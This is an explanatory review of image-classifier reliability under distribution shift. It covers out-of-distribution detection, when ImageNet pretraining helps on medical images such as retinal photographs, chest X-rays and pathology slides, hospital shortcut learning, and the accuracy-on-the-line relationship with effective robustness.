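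A change in appearance can affect familiarity scores more than a change in class. When the group mixed sketches of known objects with photographs of unknown ones, the AUROC was 46.4% for maximum softmax probability and 31.8% for ViM. Both methods tended to score the photographs of unknown objects as more familiar than the sketches of known ones.

On NINCO, the Mahalanobis method nearly halved the errors of a pretrained transformer but made ResNet-50 worse. Yang and colleagues tested no transformers and no pretrained networks, so their results do not necessarily conflict with these. The choice of method seems to matter mainly when the network has good features. It is unclear how much of the transformer's gain would remain on ImageNet-OOD, which controls for appearance more strictly than NINCO.

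By 2025, researchers could choose cleaner test sets and compare methods on shared benchmarks such as OpenOOD v1.5. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets, but it also lists ImageNet-O, whose contamination had been public for two years.

### When the class is known but the answer is wrong

A user who wants to avoid mistakes cares about all wrong answers, including those on known classes. In the last column of the table above, the plain maximum softmax probability beats every newer method. Yang and colleagues traced max-logit's weakness to pictures of known classes that the network had misclassified. Max-logit ranked these pictures as more familiar than the softmax baseline did, which helps on a test of unknown classes but makes it worse at catching mistakes.

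Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the photographs change. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. All columns but the last use the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-A with Canary (%) |
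|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 87.8 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 68.4 | 68.7 |

Confidence is only a few points worse at indicating whether an answer is correct on renditions and on ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects. On ImageNet-A it becomes a poor guide, and for ResNet-50 it is little better than chance. Filtering must account for part of this drop, because it removed the easy pictures that a network similar to the filter would have classified confidently and correctly. The other networks are less similar to the filter, but their scores also fall by 17 points or more.

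Canary, Shin and Kim's own method, adds a second signal to confidence. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from a picture's features, since these mostly repeat what the final layer already uses. It then measures how far the remainder lies from those of correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class. Both signals become percentiles, s_m for confidence and s_r for the remainder, and the final score is

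S = w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r

with the weight w tuned on ordinary validation pictures. Over 385 combinations of network and altered test, Canary matched or beat plain confidence in 379, and the worst loss was 0.02 points. The average gains were also small, from about 0.1 points for ResNet-50 to 0.9 for EfficientNet-B4. The method cannot catch a picture whose features look entirely typical of the wrong class.

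Methods designed to detect unknown classes were worse at catching ordinary mistakes. In Shin and Kim's comparison, a 2025 refinement of the Mahalanobis method averaged 46% on the altered tests with the vision transformer, while plain confidence averaged 85%. At least on these networks, a user who needs warnings about both unknown objects and ordinary mistakes probably can't get them from one such score.

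### What a high score is worth

AUROC measures only how well a classifier's confidence scores rank its right answers above its wrong ones. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Halving every confidence score would make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. A classifier with a good AUROC on ObjectNet may therefore be right more or less often than its confidence scores suggest.

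The share of wrong answers above a confidence threshold also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy, even when confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones equally well. Suppose a threshold accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 pictures, the threshold accepts 600 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the classifier is right on only 300, which is about the accuracy of a ResNet-152 on ObjectNet, the threshold accepts 225 right answers and 175 wrong ones, so 44% are wrong.

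A user can reasonably use confidence to decide which answers to check first, as long as the pictures are not as unusual as those in ImageNet-A. High confidence is weak evidence that the object belongs to a class the model was trained on, and low confidence may only mean that a familiar object looks unusual. To measure the error rate above a confidence threshold, the garden would need to label a random sample of its visitors' photographs, including any of foxgloves, and count the mistakes among the answers above that threshold.

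## Medical images: when ImageNet pretraining helps and when it does not

A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays usually has some labelled examples, so it can retrain a network. By 2019, almost everyone in medical imaging started from ImageNet weights when doing this. But medical images differ from ordinary photographs in ways that could make those weights less useful. An ImageNet picture usually has one obvious subject, while photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, all show the same organ, and the only sign of disease may be a few red dots.

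### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested how much ImageNet weights help on two large medical datasets. One had about 250,000 training photographs of retinas, for detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. The other, CheXpert, had 223,000 chest X-rays, for recognising five conditions. The group tested ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and CBR, a family of simple networks they designed with only four or five convolutional layers. They trained each network three times from random weights and three times from ImageNet weights.

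The scores are AUROCs, here for ranking images with the disease above images without it.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet top-5 accuracy (%) | Retina, random start (%) | Retina, ImageNet start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 93.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 75.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
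| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 67.6 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 73.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

Starting from ImageNet weights raised scores by at most 0.3 points. CBR-Tiny scored within a point of ResNet-50, although it is about a twentieth of the size and far worse on ImageNet.

The chest X-ray results were more mixed. With pretraining, all five networks got better at spotting oedema (fluid in the lungs), by 0.6 to 4.9 points, but four of the five got worse at spotting consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material. Averaged over the five conditions, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points for ResNet-50 to a gain of 1.8 points for CBR-LargeW. Raghu and colleagues concluded that transfer does not significantly help. That seems right for ResNet-50 but a bit too broad for the two small networks that gained almost 5 points on oedema.

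Most hospitals have far fewer than 200,000 labelled images, so Raghu and colleagues also trained on only 5,000 retinal photographs. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, while two of the small networks scored 93.6% without it and gained 0.3 points or less with it. The group took this as a sign that pretraining mainly compensates for using a network too large for the data. Still, the pretrained ResNet-50 had the best score, so it would have been a good choice for a clinic with 5,000 labelled photographs.

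### Keeping the scale and discarding the patterns

Pretrained networks also trained faster. The speedup could come from reusing features learned from photographs, from the scale of the pretrained weights (their typical size in each layer), or from both. Scale matters because a training step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones.

To separate the two, Raghu and colleagues calculated the mean μ and variance σ² of the pretrained weights in each layer, then drew new random weights for that layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance:

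w ~ N(μ, σ²)

A first-layer filter can detect vertical edges if its weights are positive on the left and negative on the right. The new filter's weights are about the same size but randomly arranged, so it no longer detects edges. Networks that started with such filters still trained considerably faster than networks with ordinary random weights. Shuffling the pretrained weights, which keeps every number but destroys the patterns, worked about as well. Part of the speed-up therefore did not come from what the network had learned about photographs.

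Scale also explained some of the gain in accuracy. The table shows ResNet-50's AUROC on the retinal task.

| Training images | Ordinary random start (%) | Scale only (%) | Full ImageNet weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | – | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, pretraining added 1.5 points, of which scale alone provided 1.1. Pretraining added hardly anything with 100,000 images.

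The reused features were mostly in the lowest layers. When the group copied only some of the pretrained layers, the first one gave the largest single gain in training speed, and edge filters calculated from a formula worked just as well in its place. The group also halved the width of ResNet-50's upper part and started it from random weights without losing training speed or accuracy. These results fit Yosinski and colleagues' finding that early layers are the most general.

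The higher ImageNet features can still be useful on retinal images. When the group froze the lower layers and trained only the rest, ImageNet features did much better than random ones. With enough labelled images, though, a network can learn replacements for the higher ImageNet features during fine-tuning.

### Which datasets and networks gain

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison on five datasets with four kinds of network. Having all three starting points lets one split the gain from pretraining into two parts:

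full − random = (scale only − random) + (full − scale only)

The first bracket is the gain from scale, and the second is the gain from learned patterns. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for a random start, scale only and full ImageNet weights, in that order. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. The retinal and skin tasks use different measures from the other three, so scores are comparable only within a row.

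| Dataset | Images | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (APTOS 2019) | 3,662 | 84.5 / 84.8 / 88.8 | 68.4 / 72.1 / 89.4 |
| Mammograms (CBIS-DDSM) | 10,239 | 91.9 / 93.3 / 95.7 | 90.7 / 89.5 / 94.9 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 25,331 | 66.4 / 63.5 / 79.5 | 57.6 / 60.7 / 82.4 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 224,316 | 79.6 / 79.4 / 80.0 | 74.0 / 73.4 / 79.2 |
| Lymph-node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 327,680 | 94.8 / 95.9 / 96.0 | 92.1 / 91.6 / 96.2 |

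ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50's score on lymph-node tissue by only 1.2 points, 1.1 of which came from the scale of the pretrained weights. It raised the score on skin lesions by 13.1 points, all from learned patterns, since scale alone lowered the score. Matsoukas and colleagues concluded that *Transfusion* had found an isolated case, in which a CNN is trained on a lot of data that look unlike ImageNet.

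The retinal row supports them. It covers only 3,662 photographs, of the same kind that Raghu and colleagues used, and learned patterns provided 4.0 of the 4.3 points that ResNet-50 gained. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result at 10,000 images, where the scale of the pretrained weights provided most of the gain, although the two studies used different measures and training settings.

On every dataset, including the largest, the transformer benefited from patterns learned in pretraining. A CNN's design builds in useful assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. A transformer has to learn these from data, and even 327,680 medical images were apparently too few. The amount of data needed to do without pretraining therefore depends on the network.

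### Bigger networks and bigger collections

Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) tested whether much more pretraining would help in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with their largest network, which had 380 million weights and was pretrained on 300 million labelled web images. The larger network scored 1.2 points higher in AUROC on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and 5.3 points higher in accuracy on skin conditions. It also matched the ResNet-50 with 62% of the training data for mammograms, 41% for chest X-rays and 30% for skin conditions.

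The baseline was already pretrained, so these results compare more pretraining with less and don't show how either compares with training from scratch. The gains also combine the effects of a larger network and a larger pretraining collection. More images helped at every network size, but the 14 million in ImageNet-21K worked nearly as well as the 300 million, so returns seem to diminish quickly. When the group cut the medical training data, every network lost accuracy at about the same relative rate. The largest network needed less data to match the baseline because it started from a higher score.

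Some evidence suggests that larger collections produce more reusable features. In an analysis that Mustafa and colleagues call exploratory, the deep layers of the bigger networks stayed closer to their starting point after pretraining on ImageNet-21K or the web images than after pretraining on ImageNet. Large networks change little in training even from random weights, as Raghu and colleagues had warned, but this can't explain a difference between networks of the same size.

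### Pretraining on medical images instead

If photographs are a poor match for tissue samples, pretraining on images of tissue might work better. A fair test changes only the pretraining images, but few comparisons do this.

Sharma, Ehsan and colleagues (2021), in *HistoTransfer*, compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on pathology images. They used 413 microscope images of gut biopsies from 124 children, about half of whom had coeliac disease. A digitised slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, so they cut each one into patches, computed features for every patch with a frozen network, and trained a small network to combine them into a diagnosis. Pathology pretraining raised the AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 90.3% to 93.7%, a DenseNet-121 from 91.1% to 93.1% and a ResNet-50 from 88.4% to 90.6%.

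The ResNet-18 comparison changed the training method as well as the images, because the pathology version used self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The other two pathology versions learned from labelled images, so their comparisons are closer to like-for-like. All three results come from a test set of only about 80 images, so gaps of two or three points could partly be chance. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap for DenseNet-121, whose ImageNet version then reached 92.9%.

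In *Mitigating Overfitting in Medical Imaging*, Matas, Nogales and colleagues (2025) compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one of the same design trained without labels on a Spanish hospital's own close-up pictures of skin lesions. Validation accuracy was 75% for the ImageNet network and 65% for the hospital's. The group nevertheless argued that the hospital's network generalises better, because its training and validation accuracy were almost equal, while the ImageNet network scored 87% in training. But the ImageNet network was more accurate on pictures neither had trained on, which matters more to patients than a small gap between training and validation scores. The study is also weak evidence against medical pretraining, because the hospital's network learned by compressing and reconstructing pictures with a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁸, so low that it may hardly have learned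 anything.

Modern pathology encoders, networks that turn patches of tissue images into features for other programs, are trained on far more data than ImageNet classifiers. The best known is UNI. According to *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), it has 307 million weights and was trained with a self-supervised method called DINOv2 on over 100 million patches from about 100,000 slides. That is about 12 times the weights and 80 times the images of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the training method is also different. If UNI does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

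The specialist models are just as hard to compare with each other, because they differ in size and in the amount of pretraining data. *CellPath-Bench* (2026) lists pathology encoders with 86 million to 1.1 billion weights, pretrained on 29,000 to 3.1 million slides.

### DINOv3 against the specialists

DINOv3, a general encoder trained without labels on about 1.7 billion ordinary images, is a better comparison for UNI. *DaX* (2026) lists DINOv3's large version at 300 million weights and UNI at 304 million, so they are almost the same size, although their data and training methods still differ.

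In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv3 on a wide range of medical tasks. They kept the encoder frozen and trained only small additions, such as a linear probe for chest X-rays. They fed in greyscale images as three identical colour channels and three-dimensional scans one slice at a time.

DINOv3 did well on chest X-rays and beat medical encoders such as BiomedCLIP on several tasks. On pathology slides, it did much worse than UNI and CONCH, another pathology encoder, which was trained on about 1.2 million captioned tissue images. It was also weak at tracing nerve cells in electron microscope images of fly and mouse brains, and at outlining tumours in PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Larger versions of the model and higher-resolution images did not reliably improve results.

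DINOv3's weakness on brain tissue may come partly from the set-up. Following a nerve cell from slice to slice is a three-dimensional problem, but the frozen encoder processed each slice separately. Because the encoder was frozen, the results also don't rule out that a fine-tuned DINOv3 could catch up.

DINOv3's good result on chest X-rays depends on which model it is compared with. BiomedCLIP learned from figures in research articles, which cover many kinds of medical image. *RadJEPA* (2026) compared DINOv3 with an encoder pretrained specifically on chest X-rays. The two had similar numbers of weights, and DINOv3 did worse on every task. It also did worse than the older DINOv2 on many of them, but that version of DINOv2 had about 13 times as many weights. The specialist encoder's developers ran this comparison and had an interest in the result. The two studies are compatible if DINOv3 beats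 encoders trained on a mix of medical images but loses to those trained on large numbers of the kind of image being tested.

### Unfamiliar images, small signs and plentiful data

Matsoukas and colleagues say that pretraining helps less as medical images become less like ImageNet's. They measured each medical dataset's distance from ImageNet by comparing the average and spread of a network's features on the two. Skin lesions were closest at 141, followed by mammograms at 155, retinal photographs at 160, chest X-rays at 181 and lymph-node tissue at 202. ResNet-50 gained least from pretraining on the two most distant datasets, but these were also the two largest, so either distance or size could explain the smaller gains.

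Raghu and colleagues' retinal experiment varied only the amount of data, and the benefit of pretraining almost vanished with 100,000 images. The evidence that plentiful data makes pretraining unnecessary for a CNN is therefore stronger than the evidence about distance from ImageNet. DINOv3's trouble with electron microscopy and PET suggests that distance matters too. Colour may be part of that distance, since *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (Zhao, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary transfer did better on colour medical images and self-supervised pretraining did better on grey ones. But mammograms are grey, and every network that Matsoukas and colleagues tested on them gained from pretraining.

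Small signs of disease can also be lost when an image is shrunk to fit the network. Most ImageNet networks take images about 224 pixels wide. The mammograms that Mustafa and colleagues used were 2,048 pixels wide, so a spot 18 pixels across would shrink to two. When they trained networks at several resolutions, the advantage of the larger pretrained networks tended to grow with resolution on mammograms and skin images. Chest X-rays showed no clear trend, perhaps because CheXpert's labels include large features such as an enlarged heart. The difficulty with small signs may therefore come more from shrinking the image than from the pretrained features. A study of DINOv3 on seven chest X-ray datasets makes a similar claim in its title, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025).

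The encoder's training task may matter as well. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without the radiologists' reports, was good at recognising the thin lines and tubes that doctors insert into patients. The proposed explanation is that filling in hidden parts of an image teaches a network to follow long, thin structures. Training on reports may be less effective here because radiologists often don't mention the lines and tubes.

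### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Even a well-pretrained network can learn the wrong thing from the medical images used to fine-tune it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested it on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and on 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The table shows AUROC for pneumonia.

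| Trained on | NIH (%) | Mount Sinai (%) | NIH and Mount Sinai together (%) | Indiana (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 93.1% on the combined test set, but only 73.3% and 80.5% on the two hospitals separately. The combined score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, gives an AUROC of 86.1%. AUROC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick one is ranked higher. If those label rates hold in the test set, about 73% of pairs have a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and this ranking gets all of them right.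 In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right.

A network can exploit this only if it can tell where an X-ray comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal token on the patient was a strong clue, but in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without a mistake. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images afterwards.

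They then built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 73.9% on new X-rays from those hospitals and 73.2% on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 89.9% and 64.1%. The score clearly rose at the training hospitals, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

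These results do not show that ImageNet weights cause the problem, because the group did not train a network from scratch for comparison. The researchers suspect that shrinking X-rays to 224 pixels makes the problem worse by removing real signs of disease. Combining the hospitals' data was not necessarily a mistake, because the network trained on both had the highest score in Indiana, although that score was below 93.1%.

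Better pretraining may reduce how much performance a network loses at a new hospital. When Mustafa and colleagues tested their CheXpert networks on NIH X-rays, the largest network's lead over the baseline grew from 1.2 to 1.9 points. The best and worst networks differed by about one point on CheXpert test images and by more than four on NIH images. A hospital choosing between pretrained networks could easily miss such a difference unless it tests them on its own labelled X-rays.

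## Does a better ImageNet score predict better results elsewhere?

A hospital or botanical garden can usually label some pictures like those it already has, but not like those it will get next year. Choosing a classifier would be easier if the best one on familiar pictures were also the best on unfamiliar ones. Recht and colleagues found that this largely held on ImageNetV2, where every network lost accuracy but the ranking hardly changed. Larger studies then found an even tighter relationship on many tests, with a formula using two fitted numbers to predict a network's accuracy on new photographs to within about a percentage point. The formula fails on other datasets, and some researchers now argue that it obscures cases where models that do better on familiar pictures do worse on unfamiliar ones.

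All of this concerns new pictures of classes a model already knows, not transfer to new tasks.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet networks on ImageNet's own test photographs against their accuracy on ImageNetV2. Every network did worse on the new photographs, but the points lay almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation between networks that a line accounts for, rounded to 1.00. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

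In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely this holds. Many of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. R² was 0.997 for a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.990 for the original test set with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images.

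How a model reached its accuracy on one test made little difference to its accuracy on the other. On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same line as deep networks. Stopping the training early, or using as little as 1% of the training pictures, lowered accuracy on both tests but kept the model on the line. Existing theory had not predicted such regularity. It only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, so two equally accurate models could still differ greatly on new pictures.

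### Why the probit scale straightens the line

The points fall on a straight line only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a trend in raw percentages has to bend somewhere. Miller and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy p with the probit transform:

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so the step from 84.1% to 97.7% is as large as the step from 50% to 84.1%. Taori and colleagues used log odds, which have nearly the same effect.

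The probit also has a natural meaning in a simple case. Take a linear classifier for two classes, and give each picture a score that is positive when the classifier is right. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and spread s, the share above zero is Φ(m/s). The probit of the accuracy is then just m/s. Now suppose that in the new pictures the classes lie closer together, so that the mean is α times as large, and that the spread is γ times as large. The new probit is

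(α × m) / (γ × s) = (α/γ) × old probit

This is a straight line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% accuracy drops to 75.8%.

Miller and colleagues proved a version of this in which the shift also moves the classes in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a classifier uses, so the move hardly changes the scores. The proof requires the classifier to be independent of that direction. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a direction that lowers the scores far more, and extra pretraining data might contain information about the shift and lift a model above the line.

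The theory also predicts that the linear relationship will break down if the shift changes the shape of the data's spread as well as its size. Ordinary random noise varies independently at each pixel, while real pictures vary in patterns across many pixels. Adding ordinary noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of only 0.44, but noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures gave 0.93.

That is good support for such a simple model, but the model covers only two classes and linear classifiers. It also predicts a line through zero, whereas the fitted line for ImageNetV2 has a clear downward offset.

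### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new pictures mostly follows from accuracy on old ones, a training method can appear to make a network robust just by making it more accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy on the shifted test minus what the line predicts:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

where β is the line fitted to standard models, converted back to percentages. A network on the line has ρ = 0.

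For 50 ImageNet networks, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the line

probit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.946 × probit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.309

ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet, and the probit of 0.761 is 0.7095. The line predicts a probit of 0.946 × 0.7095 − 0.309 = 0.362 on ImageNetV2, or 64.1% accuracy. ResNet-50 actually scored 63.3%, so its effective robustness is −0.8 points. Taori and colleagues got −0.77 with their own line. The best network in the original ImageNetV2 study scored 82.9% on ImageNet and 72.2% on ImageNetV2. Its accuracy fell two points less than ResNet-50's, but the line also predicts 72.2% for a network with its ImageNet score.

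Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, divides accuracy on shifted data by in-distribution accuracy. By that measure, ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy and the best network keeps 87%, so the best network looks clearly more robust. The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion, as in Ponnock's experiments, where models trained for longer scored higher on the ratio but tended to score lower under the original definition.

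A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. Replacing half of ResNet-50's answers with random guesses among the 1,000 classes lowers its accuracy to 38.1% on ImageNet and 31.7% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 27.6% on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 38.1% on ImageNet, so the random guesses produce an effective robustness of about 4 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted dataset compared with the same model before the change. In this example, relative robustness is −31.6 points. A useful method needs positive values of both.

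### Most robustness methods stayed on the line

The 2020 study by Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, making it about 100 times as large as earlier comparisons. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or altered training pictures, and 30 were trained on substantially more data. Most of the conditions were synthetic, meaning that a program had altered the photographs. Seven were natural shifts, which used unaltered pictures.

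The table shows a few of the models. The middle column is accuracy averaged over many kinds of corruption, and the last is effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points.

| Network and training | ImageNet (%) | Corrupted pictures (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix (altered training pictures) | 75.82 | 58.29 | −0.08 |
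| ResNet-50, pictures with painted textures only | 60.18 | 39.42 | 1.40 |
| ResNet-50, one form of adversarial training | 62.42 | 32.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google pictures | 79.20 | 53.49 | −0.23 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.18 | 47.33 | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram pictures | 85.09 | 64.77 | 1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million Google pictures | 88.32 | – | 1.11 |

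DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures by almost 17 percentage points, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still about what its ImageNet score predicted. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the ImageNet score predicts) on corrupted pictures had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Resistance to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

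More training data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the line predicted 8.6. GoogLeNet, a standard network with no robustness method at all, had an effective robustness of 1.01, so a gain of 1.11 is within the ordinary scatter. The ResNet-101 gained nothing from 300 million pictures. (CLIP later became the main departure from the line.)

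To test whether the number of training images matters, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on subsets of ImageNet as small as a thirty-second of the full set. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on other test sets. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. All the subsets came from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether data from a different source would help.

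The negative result is strongest for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions, DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than the line predicted, but the ResNet-50s among them usually started out less accurate than a standard ResNet-50 and remained less accurate.

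### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drawing the line for a new kind of picture requires labelling some of those pictures, and a user who has done so can measure accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for labels by counting how often pairs of networks gave the same answer. When accuracy lay on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset, so the agreement line can be used to estimate the accuracy line.

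The botanical garden could use this with a collection of classifiers and unlabelled photographs from visitors. It would measure how often each pair of classifiers agrees on the garden's old pictures and on the new ones, convert both agreement rates to probits and fit a line. If the points lie close to the line, the garden can use the line's slope and offset to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new pictures from its known accuracy on the old ones.

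| Test | Accuracy: slope, offset | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope, offset | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camera traps | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

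For ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, the agreement line predicts an accuracy of 66.1%, about 3 points too high. Baek and colleagues report that their full method is off by 2 points or less on average where agreement falls on a line. The two lines are far apart on the camera traps, where the accuracy line predicts 71% and the agreement line 60% for a model with 80% accuracy at familiar locations. A user would at least have some warning, because the R² for agreement is also low and can be computed without labels.

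The method has worked in experiments so far, but it has no general guarantee, since networks that all make the same mistake on new pictures would agree and still be wrong. Baek and colleagues found the matching slopes only in neural networks, although accuracy also follows a line for older methods.

### When the more accurate model does worse

The tissue slides in the last row come from Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset whose test slides are from a hospital that contributed no training slides. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new one. Starting from ImageNet weights did not make accuracy at the familiar hospitals any more closely related to accuracy at the new one.

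A classifier can become more accurate on familiar pictures while becoming less accurate on new ones. Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right answer in 80% of all pictures, familiar or new, while the background does so in 90% of familiar pictures (those like the training set) but only 10% of new ones. A classifier that follows the background in a fraction w of pictures, and the shape in the rest, has an accuracy of 80 + 10w per cent on familiar pictures and 80 − 70w per cent on new ones. For every point it gains on familiar pictures, it loses 7 on new ones. If the background is right in 85% of new pictures instead, relying on it raises both accuracies. A positive relationship between the two accuracies therefore does not show that models avoid shortcuts, because a shortcut that still mostly works also produces one.

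An earlier large comparison by Wenzel and colleagues had found no real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, thought that such studies had compared too narrow a range of models. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the final layer, using ten new seeds and ten lengths of training for each seed, which gave 1,000 classifiers in total. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one, though the differences at the familiar hospitals were small.

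To get more variety, they also trained final layers in groups of 24 with an added penalty:

total loss = classification loss + λ × similarity between the classifiers

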